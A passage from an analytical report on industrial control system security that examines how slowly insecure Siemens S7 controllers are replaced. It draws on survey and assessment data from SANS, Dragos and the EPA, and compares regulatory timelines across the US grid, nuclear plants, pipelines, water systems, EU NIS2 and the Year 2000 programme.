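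The agencies urge owners to install patches, and the attackers can also exploit known flaws in these models. But the agencies named no new vulnerability, as the consultancy 1898 & Co. notes in *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers*. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* says, "There is no single patch, because there is no single flaw."

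A controller that is insecure by design carries out commands from any sender, even when fully patched. As early as 2013, Pauna and Moulinos quoted the view that the most serious vulnerabilities in control systems are "deliberate design features, not bugs".

Even immediate patching of every flaw would not hinder attackers who use S7comm as intended. Some controllers have a password or a mode switch that their owners have left off, and turning it on costs little. The agencies advise setting a password on every S7 controller and letting only listed engineering computers connect. If a controller cannot check who is sending it messages, its owner has to put a barrier in front of it or buy a new one.

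### How long controllers stay in service

One example is Siemens's S7-300 line, which included a controller that Stuxnet attacked. The line had been on the market since 1994, according to the dealer Classic Automation's *Siemens S7-300 and ET 200M Phase-Out* (2025). *The end of an era* (2025), by another dealer, Automation Trader, reports that Siemens started phasing out the line on 1 October 2023, stopped regular deliveries on 1 October 2025 and expects to supply spare parts until about 2033. Siemens thus kept selling the line for fifteen years after Stuxnet was discovered. Twelve weeks after the last regular deliveries, attackers stopped an S7-300 in the Polish heat and power plant.

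Siemens also plans to phase out the first generation of the S7-1200, a smaller and newer controller that is on the agencies' list too. Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1200* gives 1 November 2026 as the start of the phase-out. Customers can order new units until 31 October 2027 and spare parts until about 2036. Siemens advertises the second generation as meeting IEC 62443-4-2, an international security standard for industrial components, and offers a tool that transfers existing programs.

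The end of spare parts encourages owners to replace their controllers but doesn't force them to. Siemens raises the price of parts once regular production ends, according to *Siemens SIMATIC S7-300 / ET 200M* by the dealer EICHLER, which repairs old units and sells parts for them. An owner who bought an S7-300 in its last month of sale and uses it for 20 years will retire it in 2045, 35 years after Stuxnet was discovered.

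Plants replace ordinary computers sooner than controllers. Siemens promises spare parts for most of its industrial PCs, which run operator screens and engineering software, for only two to five years after their phase-out begins (*Spare Parts Supply Details*, 2025). Plants are therefore under more pressure to replace these computers, which they could have patched, than to replace controllers.

### The replacement arithmetic

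These notices give dates but not the number of controllers still running, so they cannot be used to measure how fast owners replace controllers. In a simple benchmark model, controllers last *L* years, their ages are evenly spread and owners retire the oldest first, so owners replace 1/*L* of them each year. With a 20-year life, that is 5 per cent a year, half of them in ten years and all in twenty. Replacing them all in *T* years requires *L*/*T* times the normal rate, which for a three-year programme is 20/3, or about 6.7.

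| Service life | Replaced per year | Half replaced after | Rate needed to finish in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 5 years | 3.3 times normal |
| 15 years | 6.7% | 7.5 years | 5 times normal |
| 20 years | 5% | 10 years | 6.7 times normal |
| 30 years | 3.3% | 15 years | 10 times normal |

NIST's range of 10 to 15 years would make the task easier than the 20-year example. Thomas and colleagues and CISA both describe equipment that stays in place for decades, which would make it harder.

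The model overstates how quickly owners replace insecure controllers, because many replace a controller when it breaks, and the ones that break are not necessarily the oldest or least secure. If 5 per cent of all controllers fail at random each year, half of the insecure ones are still running after thirteen and a half years, and more than a third after twenty. This decline also begins only when owners stop buying insecure models, which for the S7-300 was October 2025 at the earliest.

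If controllers last 20 years, the utility with forty pumping stations replaces two a year. Under a three-year programme it would replace thirteen or fourteen a year, and the same few engineers who handle everything else would have to do the work. Under the model's assumptions, the utility would also scrap working controllers an average of 8.5 years early, losing more than 40 per cent of the service life it paid for.

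Other owners would be competing for the same contractors. If a whole country tried to finish in three years, manufacturers would have to supply nearly seven times the usual number of controllers and would then get very few orders for years, so they would have little reason to build new factories. A sensible programme would start with the controllers that could hurt people or cut off a town's services. Replacing the most dangerous tenth in three years takes 3.3 per cent of the stock a year, which is less than the normal rate of 5 per cent, so no extra controllers would be needed if owners chose which to replace by danger instead of by age.

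Owners also have to switch on the new hardware's protections. The agencies' list of targeted models includes the S7-1500, the successor to the S7-300.

### Can segmentation stand in for replacement?

Many engineers would object that replacing controllers does not determine how fast systems are hardened, because an insecure controller is dangerous only to the extent that an attacker can reach it. Installing a firewall takes far less time than replacing the controllers behind it.

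Research on alternatives to patching supports this. Huff and colleagues took 198 exploited flaws that could matter in a plant, identified the attack techniques and derived 252 workarounds. Network segmentation came up far more often than any other. They rated its effect themselves and did not test it in a working plant, so the study is better evidence of how widely segmentation applies than of how well it works. The August advisory also supports segmentation, since the S7 scripts are useless to someone who cannot get a message to the controller.

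The weakness of the argument is that the barrier is itself made of products with flaws and passwords. Sylvanite's 48-hour attacks were on such equipment, and 73 per cent of all the incidents that Dragos has investigated involved compromised logins to a VPN or jump host. Segmentation shifts patching from hundreds of controllers to a handful of firewalls and gateways, which can be patched without stopping the process. This is an improvement only if the owner patches them within days.

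The barrier also has to hold for as long as the old controllers stay in use. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 5 per cent chance each year of letting a determined attacker through. The chance of at least one failure is then 14 per cent over three years and 64 per cent over twenty. With a 1 per cent chance each year, the twenty-year figure is 18 per cent. A twenty-year replacement cycle can therefore be tolerable if the barrier is well maintained, but neglecting it leaves the plant about as exposed as its oldest controller.

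## Surveys and site assessments

Surveys and site assessments can show whether owners maintain the firewalls that protect their old controllers, which internet scans and product notices cannot. In surveys, operators describe their own defences, while in assessments, hired specialists or government inspectors examine them. Both count how many plants have a weakness at a given time, so they show the speed of hardening only if someone later repeats them at similar plants with the same questions.

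### What operators report

The SANS Institute has surveyed industrial security staff since 2017. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports the answers of 330 people. A fifth worked in energy and 16 per cent in information technology, and the most common jobs were security analyst, manager and architect. The sample probably includes few people like the two operators who run the waterworks in Cavendish, Vermont.

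About 73 respondents (22 per cent) had a security incident in their control systems in the previous 12 months, and the timings below are based on their answers. Remediation means removing the intruder and restoring normal operation.

| Stage | Within 24 hours | 2–7 days | 8–30 days | Over a month | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to detection | 49% | 14% | 8% | 17% | 13% |
| Detection to containment | 65% | 13% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
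| Containment to remediation | 37% | 22% | 14% | 19% | 8% |

Some of the delay in remediation is justified because staff cannot simply wipe and restart a plant. The SANS Institute notes that they have to check every change before restarting a process that affects pressure, power flow or chemical reactions.

Christopher's conclusion that the average incident is detected and contained within 48 hours is too optimistic. An incident has to be both detected and contained quickly to meet that mark, so at most 49 per cent did. If detection speed and containment speed were independent, the share would be about a third.

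The first row also gives a rough idea of what a faster attacker would gain. Defenders noticed 71 per cent of these break-ins within 30 days, 63 per cent within a week and 49 per cent within a day. If AI tools let an intruder do a month's preparation in a day, the chance of being noticed before finishing it would fall from 71 to 49 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because the survey cannot include intrusions that nobody noticed, and some of the quick detections will have come after the damage, as when ransomware displays its demand.

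Staff have the least visibility into the systems where an attack does the most harm. Twenty per cent of respondents reported full visibility at Level 3, the site-wide systems, and only 10 per cent at Level 2, which holds the operator screens and SCADA software. Sandworm sent its commands from Level 2 in its October 2022 attack in Ukraine. Eighteen per cent of respondents said their monitoring covered all or most of the equipment at remote sites such as pumping stations.

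Another 31 per cent had no formal central list of their remote access points, or no list at all. This helps explain the forgotten modems at water utilities and the old VPN account at Colonial Pipeline. Sixty per cent of respondents said a lack of money, time or staff stopped them from securing remote access fully, and 46 per cent named old equipment.

### One year later

The SANS Institute published its next survey, with 696 respondents, on 10 November 2026. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Several of the questions match those in the 2025 survey.

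| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident in the past 12 months | 22% | 34% |
| Incidents detected within 24 hours | 49% | 41% |
| Full visibility across office and plant networks | 13% | 13% |
| Recovery plans tested at least once a year | 32% | 29% |
| Recovery plans never formally tested | 16% | 16% |
| Control systems fully included in recovery planning | 10% | 16% |

Most measures of preparation hardly changed. The exception is the practice in the last row, but at six points a year the remaining 84 per cent would need 14 years to adopt it. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, but this is one of the few cases where the same body asked about the same practice twice.

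The slower detection may not be real. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) and *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), by Claroty, one of the survey's sponsors, both put the earlier share at more than half, but the 2025 report's own figures add up to 49 per cent. With about 73 incidents in one year and 237 in the next, a fall of eight points could easily be chance.

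The rise in incidents is too large to be chance, and it came in a year of war and of attacks on water systems across the United States. Some of it may still come from a different mix of respondents. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the share of incidents involving theft of intellectual property rose from 6 to 31 per cent in the same year. Hinton notes that the survey report does not explain that jump. Attackers may have changed their aims that fast, but a change in who answered the survey seems at least as likely.

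The 2026 respondents also estimated how long it would take to switch automation vendors. Of these, 42 per cent said one to three years, 28 per cent said three to five, and 6 per cent said they could not switch without rebuilding the facility. Replacing insecure controllers within three years would therefore be ambitious even for many owners who had the money, at least if they were changing supplier.

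### Running the plant by hand

In the 2026 survey, 15 per cent of respondents said they were fully capable of running critical operations safely for more than 48 hours without central control, 34 per cent said they were partly capable, and 40 per cent did not know. Christopher wrote in the new report that assuming a capability without testing it does not count as having it.

Two days is a modest test of manual operation, since many outages last longer. Among the ransomware incidents in the survey, 31 per cent put the facility or a system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11 per cent for one to three months. The Ukrainian power companies were still working under constraints more than two months after the 2015 attack. Manual operation also depends on particular people, and 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key staff would delay their response to an attack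 or put it at severe risk.

Senior security executives are more confident than the main survey's respondents. In a separate questionnaire, SANS Institute asked them what would happen if attackers fully compromised the office network. All who answered expected production to continue, 38 per cent indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 per cent for a time under manual control. SANS Institute does not give the size of this sample, saying only that it was smaller than the main one.

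The two groups answered different questions, so both could be right. A plant can lose its office network and keep its SCADA software, but Colonial Pipeline shut down after losing only office computers. The executives' own exercises don't test this well either. Office IT security staff must attend 83 per cent of the drills, but plant managers and front-line operators must attend only 58 per cent.

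Twenty-seven per cent of the main sample thought they could restore their most critical facility within a day. The share was 46 per cent among organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in them. Testing presumably helps, though well-run organisations may also be more confident. Hinton cites Cohesity research that found real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. In its briefing for manufacturers, Dragos gives one to three weeks as the usual recovery time.

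### What paid assessors find

Dragos inspects plants, stages mock attacks, investigates real ones and publishes its findings each year. It says that in 2025 it found poor segmentation between office and plant networks in 81 per cent of its assessments, and adequate monitoring of the plant network in 46 per cent.

The second figure is uncertain because a chart in the firm's briefing for manufacturers appears to give 46 per cent as the share of engagements with gaps in visibility, rather than the share without them. Either way, about half of the plants could not properly see what was happening on their own networks. This is consistent with the 2025 survey, in which 49 per cent of respondents had detection tools made for industrial systems. In mock attacks, only half of the organisations noticed anything the testers did beyond the boundary between office and plant.

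Dragos also reports that 82 per cent of organisations had no clear criteria for when odd behaviour in the process should prompt a cyber investigation. Thirty per cent of its response cases began with trouble that the owner could not explain. The owners of the Saudi petrochemical plant and the smaller Polish heat plant also faced trouble they could not explain.

In the briefing, the 73 per cent of response cases with compromised VPN or jump-host logins includes cases in which attackers exploited flaws in that equipment as well as those in which they reused logins, so stronger logins would probably have prevented a smaller share. Because the figure covers every year of the firm's work, it shows that remote access has been the usual way in, but not whether owners have begun to secure it.

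### Has segmentation improved?

According to Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Insights from the Frontlines*, the company has tracked "poor security perimeters" as one of four standard findings since 2019. Figures for three years can be compared. The 2021 figure comes from a Dragos press release, the overall 2022 figure from ASIS, an association of security managers, and the figure for manufacturers from a Dragos briefing (2023).

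| Year | Who was counted | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | all service engagements | poor perimeters, improper segmentation | 77% |
| 2022 | all customers | poor perimeters | 50% |
| 2022 | manufacturers only | poor perimeters | about 82% |
| 2025 | assessments | poor segmentation of office and plant | 81% |

In its *ICS/OT Cybersecurity Year in Review 2022*, Dragos called that year's results "hopeful improvements". A fall from 77 to 50 per cent would mean that owners had repaired 35 per cent of the bad perimeters in one year. Such a pace is consistent with operators' own reports, since 32 per cent of the survey's respondents in 2025 said they had introduced or greatly expanded segmentation during the previous 12 months. But if owners had repaired 32 per cent of the remaining bad perimeters every year since 2021, only 16 per cent of plants would still have had one in 2025, and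 Dragos found five times as many.

Plants are unlikely to have removed their firewalls in the meantime, so the measure or the mix of customers must have changed, and probably both did. The earlier figures count engagements of every kind, whereas the 2025 figure counts assessments, in which someone looked for this specific fault. The gap between manufacturers and other customers in 2022 shows that the mix matters, but a change in mix cannot explain the whole rise, because nearly every customer in 2025 would then have to be a manufacturer.

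The series therefore can't be used to estimate a half-life, but it is some evidence against rapid improvement. If owners had fixed half of the bad perimeters between 2021 and 2025, the true share would have been about 39 per cent, and the new way of counting would have had to double it to reach 81. That is possible, but Dragos has published nothing to suggest so large an effect, and the simpler reading is that owners made little or no progress in those four years.

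Network segmentation also seems to matter as much as engineers believe. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026) describes intruders moving quickly from entry to impact in unsegmented networks, while similar intrusions into well-segmented networks were slower and easier to notice. This is a judgement from case work, not a measured comparison.

Monitoring has a better record. Dragos found limited or no visibility at 86 per cent of its customers in 2021 and 80 per cent in 2022. In 2025, roughly half lacked adequate monitoring. The wording changed here too, but it would make sense for monitoring to spread first, because Dragos and its competitors sell it and owners can add it without stopping the plant or redesigning the network.

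### Public inspections of water systems

Government inspectors, unlike security vendors, have no product to sell. In May 2024 the EPA announced that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of the federal drinking water law, which obliges larger utilities to assess their risks and plan for emergencies. Much of the problem was incomplete paperwork, which is weak evidence about technical security. But inspectors also found default passwords still in use, single logins shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access. The announcement came six months after the break-in at Aliquippa, which had made default passwords national news.

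The EPA's inspector general checked 1,062 drinking water systems from outside, without entering their networks, and published the results in November 2024. The systems serve about 193 million people. Ninety-seven of them, serving about 27 million, had critical or high-risk weaknesses. Another 211, serving about 83 million, had less serious ones, such as login pages visible from the internet. The systems checked serve about 180,000 people each on average, so poor security in the water sector is not limited to small towns. A check from outside may overstate the danger, because a weakness in a billing website may not give an attacker access to pumps. It also misses cellular modems that are not registered to the utility.

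That August, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the EPA had never assessed cyber risk across the water sector and had no strategy based on such an assessment. Without one, the EPA could not tell which of the sector's weaknesses were shrinking, even though it could count violations at the systems it visited.

### Sellers, customers and volunteers

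Nearly everyone who publishes figures on industrial security also sells products or services for it. Seven vendors sponsored the 2026 SANS survey, and SANS Institute itself sells courses. Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* pairs each of the survey's findings with a Dragos product meant to address it. Such firms gain from broad definitions, though they have little reason to invent numbers. *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has...* (2026), published in October by Claroty, which also sells industrial security products, reported that 58 per cent of 2,000 business and technology leaders had suffered an attack affecting operations within a year. A month later, SANS reported a figure of 34 per cent for incidents of any kind.

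The published figures probably overstate how well the average plant is defended, because of who takes part in surveys and assessments. People who answer a long questionnaire on industrial security tend to work for organisations that employ someone to handle it. Rob Lee of Dragos has said that its clients are usually firms with a mature security strategy, according to Tech Newsday's *Few companies have visibility into their ICS/OT networks*. However, some clients call Dragos because they have just been attacked, and they may be worse defended than most.

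Published data are not enough to determine the net effect of these biases. Surveys, paid assessors and the EPA all found the same kinds of fault, so the biases matter less for judging the overall level of security than for comparing years or groups, where a small shift in the sample can reverse the result.

### Do regulated sites lose less?

One such comparison, between regulated and other sites in the 2025 survey, has become a popular argument for regulation. In that survey, 58 per cent of respondents had at least one facility under mandatory security rules. Christopher found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* says this is clearly because regulation forces owners to put basic protections in place.

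These findings are based on very few cases. Of the 73 or so respondents with an incident, 13 per cent (about nine) reported financial losses or compromised data, and 8 per cent (about six) reported a risk to physical safety or reliability. If regulated organisations had 58 per cent of the incidents, they had about 42 and the others 31. For the regulated loss rate to be roughly half the other, regulated organisations would have had four of the nine losses and the others five, or 10 per cent against 16. If just one of those five losses had been at a regulated organisation instead, the rates would be 12 and 13 per cent. The safety finding is based on even fewer cases.

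Even a solid difference could have causes other than regulation. Regulated owners include large electricity companies, which have more money and engineers than a small factory and long practice in restoring supply after storms. Rules that require monitoring and reporting may also reveal small incidents that other owners miss, which lowers the average loss per incident without preventing any incidents. And a respondent counted as regulated if just one facility fell under the rules, so the incident may have happened elsewhere in the company.

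Regulation seems to change what owners buy. Controls on remote access were much more common at regulated sites, and 72 per cent of respondents who described investments made for compliance had spent more on logging, monitoring and detection. These findings do not show whether regulation reduces harm. A much better test of its effects would compare the same owners before and after a rule took effect, or owners just above and just below the size at which it applies.

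## Rules, deadlines and audits

Nobody seems to have compared the same owners before and after a security rule took effect. But the dates of laws, orders and audit reports can be used to measure three lags: from an incident or warning to a rule, from the rule to its compliance deadline, and from the deadline to a check that owners have complied. Careful owners act sooner, so the lags describe the slowest owners who still obey the law.

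### The North American grid

The blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No attacker caused it, but it led Congress in 2005 to make reliability standards binding on the electricity industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC approved the first Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which deal with security, in January 2008. Utilities had to comply in stages that ended in 2010.

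Those standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and a company that identified none escaped most of the requirements. In April 2009 Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, told the industry that only 29 per cent of the companies that owned or ran power stations had identified at least one critical asset. The loophole stayed open until July 2016, more than seven years later, when the present system took effect. That system sorts equipment into high, medium and low impact by fixed criteria.

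The standard CIP-007 sets the patch deadline for high- and medium-impact equipment. At least every 35 days, a utility must check which newly released patches apply to its systems. It then has 35 more days to install each one or write a dated plan for reducing the risk without it. A patch released just after a check can wait 70 days. One released at a random time waits an average of 17.5 days for the check, or 52.5 days in all if the utility uses its full allowance.

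The deadline is much shorter than the six to twelve months that manufacturers described to ENISA, but longer than the 24 days in which attack code typically became public in 2025. A utility can also meet it by writing a plan, so one whose next outage is eight months away can leave the flaw in place until then.

Low-impact equipment, which includes most small power stations and substations, has lighter rules. On 16 March 2023, FERC approved CIP-003-9, which requires utilities to control vendors' remote access to such equipment (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023). It took effect on 1 April 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *RF Compliance Program Update Letter*, 2026). Between those dates, attackers in Poland got into 30 small wind and solar farms through weak remote logins. In March 2026, FERC approved a stricter successor, CIP-003-11,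 for the same equipment (FERC, 2026).

The newest requirement is to monitor activity inside control networks as well as at their edge. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden malware in updates to a widely used network management program from SolarWinds. Attackers who get in through a trusted update are already past the firewall, so in January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to require internal monitoring.

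FERC approved the resulting standard, CIP-015-1, in June 2025 but found it incomplete because it covered only traffic within the protected perimeter (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity*, 2025). An attacker could take over the systems that control access to the perimeter and then enter as a trusted user, so FERC gave NERC 12 months to extend the standard to those systems. FERC approved the revised version on 10 August 2026 (Ampyx Cyber, *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*). Under the first version, control centres have until October 2028 to comply and other sites have until October 2030, which is almost ten years after the discovery that prompted the rule.

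NERC's regional bodies audit utilities every few years, and FERC audits some itself. Their published reports describe faults without naming the companies or giving the share that comply, so outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate. Penalties give only limited information about compliance. In January 2019, for example, NERC proposed a $10 million fine for 127 violations by companies it did not name.

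In autumn 2026 FERC published the lessons of that year's audits. The auditors found that some new generators were running before their owners had registered them, and that affiliates and vendors controlled many generators, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Some shared control centres had a low-impact rating. This resembles the problem of 2009, because a company that controls many small plants can do as much damage as one large plant while following the lighter rules. The auditors also raised the issue of what AI tools can access. NERC's compliance plan for 2027 treats shared control as a security risk, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

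### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first set cyber requirements in security orders in 2002 and 2003 and supported a voluntary industry programme in 2005, according to Lawson-Jenkins in *Lessons Learned During Milestones 1-7 Cybersecurity Inspections of Nuclear Power Plants*. The NRC issued a binding rule in 2009. The rule is still in force, and its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, still contains the original deadline of 23 November 2009 for operators to submit a security plan.

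Operators also proposed their own, widely varying schedules for carrying out the plans. NRC staff attributed the variation to valid operational and technical differences between sites. To avoid leaving some plants unprotected for years, the staff agreed seven interim steps with the industry. These included setting up a security team, listing critical systems, separating the most sensitive networks from the rest, controlling USB sticks and other portable devices, extending precautions against insiders, and protecting the most important equipment. The NRC says operators finished the seven steps by 31 December 2012. The eighth step, full compliance, was due by the end of 2017, according to Daily Energy Insider's 2017 article *Nuclear power plants to complete cyber security programs by end of year*.

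Utilities Service Alliance, a group of nuclear operators, reports that the NRC spread its inspections of full compliance over three years, with two pilots in 2017, which found no significant problems, and 18 more inspections in 2018. Most plants were therefore inspected in 2019 or later, at least ten years after the rule.

By the end of 2012, two and a half years after Stuxnet was discovered, every American nuclear plant had taken the interim steps of separating its networks and controlling portable devices, which were the worm's way in. The remaining measures took five more years. A regulator that requires the most useful protections first can evidently get them in place long before full compliance.

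The NRC still inspects every plant. Under its *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity*, in force since 1 January 2026, a team of three spends one week at each site every three years and examines three critical systems in about 70 hours. The inspection takes about 45 hours at plants that run realistic tests of their own defences. The NRC now instructs inspectors to keep to the minimum sample unless they have a reason to look further. A fault that appears just after an inspection can go unexamined by the NRC for three years, although operators must review their own programmes at least every two years.

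### Pipelines after Colonial

Before the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, had only voluntary guidelines. Within three weeks it issued a directive on reporting incidents, and in July it issued a second that required protective measures. An oversight board ratified the second on 17 August, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive*. TSA could act this fast because the law lets it issue emergency directives without the usual public consultation.

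Operators objected strongly to the second directive, issued in July 2021, according to The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines*, and a year later TSA (2022) had to replace its prescriptive measures with performance-based ones. A prescriptive rule might set the number of days for installing a patch, whereas a performance-based rule sets the required result and lets each company propose how to reach it. Companies had until late October 2022 to submit their plans, more than 17 months after the attack.

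TSA has renewed the directive, with revisions, about once a year. The July 2024 version was TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), and its successor took effect on 3 May 2025. Companies must identify their critical systems, segment their networks, control access and monitor continuously, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent regulation, which would also cover railways.

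At the start of 2026, almost five years after the Colonial attack, TSA had still not issued a permanent rule, and the country's most important pipelines were operating under an emergency directive. TSA was seeking approval to keep collecting the paperwork the directive requires (*Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*). The request covered three more years and about 100 companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*.

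The companies do most of the checking themselves. Each year they send TSA a plan for assessing their own defences, and they must assess every measure within three years. TSA may inspect them, but it publishes no results, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 100 companies have separated their pumps from their office computers.

### Water systems and the European Union

In March 2023 the EPA told states to examine cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems, presenting this as an interpretation of existing rules. States and water associations sued, a court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Sabin cites the episode as one of several in which legal, political and funding obstacles blocked stronger security rules.

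The opponents had practical objections as well as legal ones, since state inspectors know more about pipes and chlorine than about networks. But states normally inspect water systems that serve residents every three years. If the requirement had survived, nearly all of those systems would have had an inspection that covered cybersecurity by March 2026, four months before the attacks on American water systems. An inspector might have missed a forgotten modem but would have had a good chance of finding a factory password. At the time of the attacks, no federal rule required water utilities to keep their controllers off the internet.

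The European Union has the opposite problem, a broad law that many of its members were slow to adopt. NIS2, its second directive on network and information security, dates from December 2022 and sets minimum standards in 18 critical sectors, including energy. Because it is a directive, governments must write it into national law before it binds companies. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 17 October 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026).

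The European Commission sent formal warnings to the other 23 member states, according to its *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose NIS2 Directive*. In summer 2026 it took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court and asked for fines, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. By then the four were more than 20 months late in adopting the directive. The Commission had already proposed amendments to NIS2 in January 2026 to make it clearer, according to CDE Almería, a university documentation centre.

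### The Year 2000 programme

To prepare for the year 2000, the American electricity industry checked nearly all of its control equipment in about fifteen months. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of a year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Any device with a clock could have the fault, including protective relays and PLCs, so utilities first had to list these devices and find out what was inside them. Many plants have yet to make a similar inventory for security.

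In May 1998 the Department of Energy asked NERC to assess the industry's readiness. From July the companies that ran the high-voltage grid filled in a standard spreadsheet every month. NERC's report on the results up to November is in a hearing record of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (1999). By November, 194 of the 198 companies were taking part. NERC published the totals but kept individual answers anonymous.

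NERC set targets of 31 May 1999 for completing Year 2000 repairs and testing and 30 June for having everything essential ready. It promised closer supervision of any company that expected to be late without good reason, missed two monthly reports in a row, had no written plan, or ran a programme that did not report to senior management. Some companies spent $100 million or more.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999) reported that between the third and fourth quarters of 1998, the average grid company's inventory went from 87 to 96 per cent complete, and its repairs and testing from 28 to 44 per cent. At that rate, repairs and testing would have lasted until mid-October 1999, and 46 per cent of the companies expected to miss the June target. But on 3 August, NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999) reported that more than 99 per cent of critical elements were ready.

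The unfinished share was halving about every eight months in autumn 1998, and about every six weeks from then until August 1999. The two figures are rough because they use somewhat different measures, but the work clearly sped up as the deadline approached. In the water HMI case, which had no deadline, owners acted quickly at first and then slowed down.

Utilities that expected to be late said they were mainly waiting for a scheduled outage or for parts from a vendor. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had planned to repair five fossil-fuel plants, about a quarter of its capacity, in November and December 1999. After GAO objected, TVA worked out what earlier shutdowns would cost and moved three of the five to June. Outage schedules can therefore depend partly on cost, even when they appear to be set by technical limits.

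The programme has three weaknesses as a model. Companies reported their own progress, and GAO did not validate the figures. GAO also found that about 73 per cent of municipal distributors had not reported their status. Finally, most essential components needed only testing. NERC found a date problem in fewer than 3 per cent of them, and most of those only displayed the wrong date.

According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), experts had expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail, but later testing put the figure at 0.001 per cent. Countries that had prepared less also had little trouble. The Y2K programme is therefore good evidence of how fast an industry can list and test its equipment, but weak evidence of how fast it could replace controllers that are insecure by design.

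In autumn 1999 GAO reported that 75 of the 103 US nuclear reactors were ready for the year 2000 date change, and that all 103 had fixed any problem that could affect a safe shutdown. The NRC and the industry had started working on this in 1996, so it took about three years, compared with more than eight for the cybersecurity rule. But the date problem was easier, because most reactors had analogue protection systems, which the date change could not affect.

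### The lags compared

The table gives the three lags for each case. The warning that starts the first lag is in brackets because choosing it takes some judgement.

| Rule | Warning to rule | Rule to compliance date | Compliance date to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CIP grid standards | 4½ years (2003 blackout) | up to about 3 years | audits every 3 to 6 years |
| CIP-003-9, vendor access | about 3 years (start of NERC's project) | 3 years | in force only since April 2026 |
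| CIP-015, internal monitoring | 4½ years (SolarWinds) | 3¼ years for control centres, 5¼ for other sites | not before late 2028 |
| Nuclear cyber rule | about 7 years (orders of 2002) | nearly 4 years for interim steps, nearly 9 in full | up to about 3 years |
| Pipeline directive | about 10 weeks (Colonial) | 15 months, including the rewrite | up to 3 years, mostly by the companies |
| EPA water requirement | 2 years (Oldsmar) | none; from the next state inspection | withdrawn after 7 months |
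| EU's NIS2 | 2 years (Commission's proposal) | 22 months | 4 of 27 states on time |
| Year 2000 programme | about 2 years (first warnings, 1996) | 13 months | about 1 month, self-reported |

The first lag seems to depend more on legal powers than on how serious the danger is. TSA could issue an emergency directive and did so within weeks, but the EPA had no such power over water systems, and its attempt to regulate them failed. FERC cannot write the standards itself, so even when it issues an urgent order, NERC must draft the standard and the industry must vote on it.

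The second lag is mostly a choice. Regulators gave utilities three years to control vendors' remote logins, but Colonial dealt with its old VPN account within about a month. Utilities have many sites, contracts to renegotiate and equipment to buy, so some of this time is reasonable. However, the Year 2000 programme covered about 3,000 electricity companies in 13 months, and a utility could at least have listed its vendors' logins in that time.

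### What a cyber threat lacks

Utilities had to fix the Year 2000 bug by a date they could not postpone, but a cyberattack has no set date, and most owners will not suffer one in any given year. If a water utility puts its yearly risk at 1 in 500, roughly the share of water systems serving residents that attackers targeted in July 2026, putting off the work by a month adds a risk of about 1 in 6,000. The calculation is the same the next month, so the utility can keep putting off the work and leave its modem in place.

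Attackers, unlike the date fault, also search for devices that an inventory has missed. One overlooked modem can let an attacker into a pumping station, whereas a utility that overlooked one relay in 1999 would most likely have seen a wrong date on a log. A device that passed the Year 2000 test needed no further work, but a controller that is safe today can become vulnerable when somebody publishes a new flaw or finds a new use for an old protocol.

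Testing for the date fault was simple because an engineer could set the clock forward and watch what happened. Security has no comparable test. A plant can hire people to attack it, but if they fail to get in, others might still succeed.

It is also harder to be open about cybersecurity than it was about Y2K. NERC's report of August 1999 named 251 organisations that were ready, and anyone could work out who was missing. A similar list of utilities with secured controllers would let attackers identify the others. Monthly totals without names carry much less risk, and NERC published these through most of the Y2K programme. A regulator could collect monthly totals of exposed controllers, shared passwords and untested backups to see whether they were falling.

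A regulator can also set a deadline, but it will have less force than the year 2000 did because the regulator can change it. The NRC revised operators' schedules for its cyber rule when they asked. A short deadline for a few simple measures, with a list of named exceptions and an executive responsible for each exception, would come closest to the conditions of 1999.

### Do rules speed up the work?

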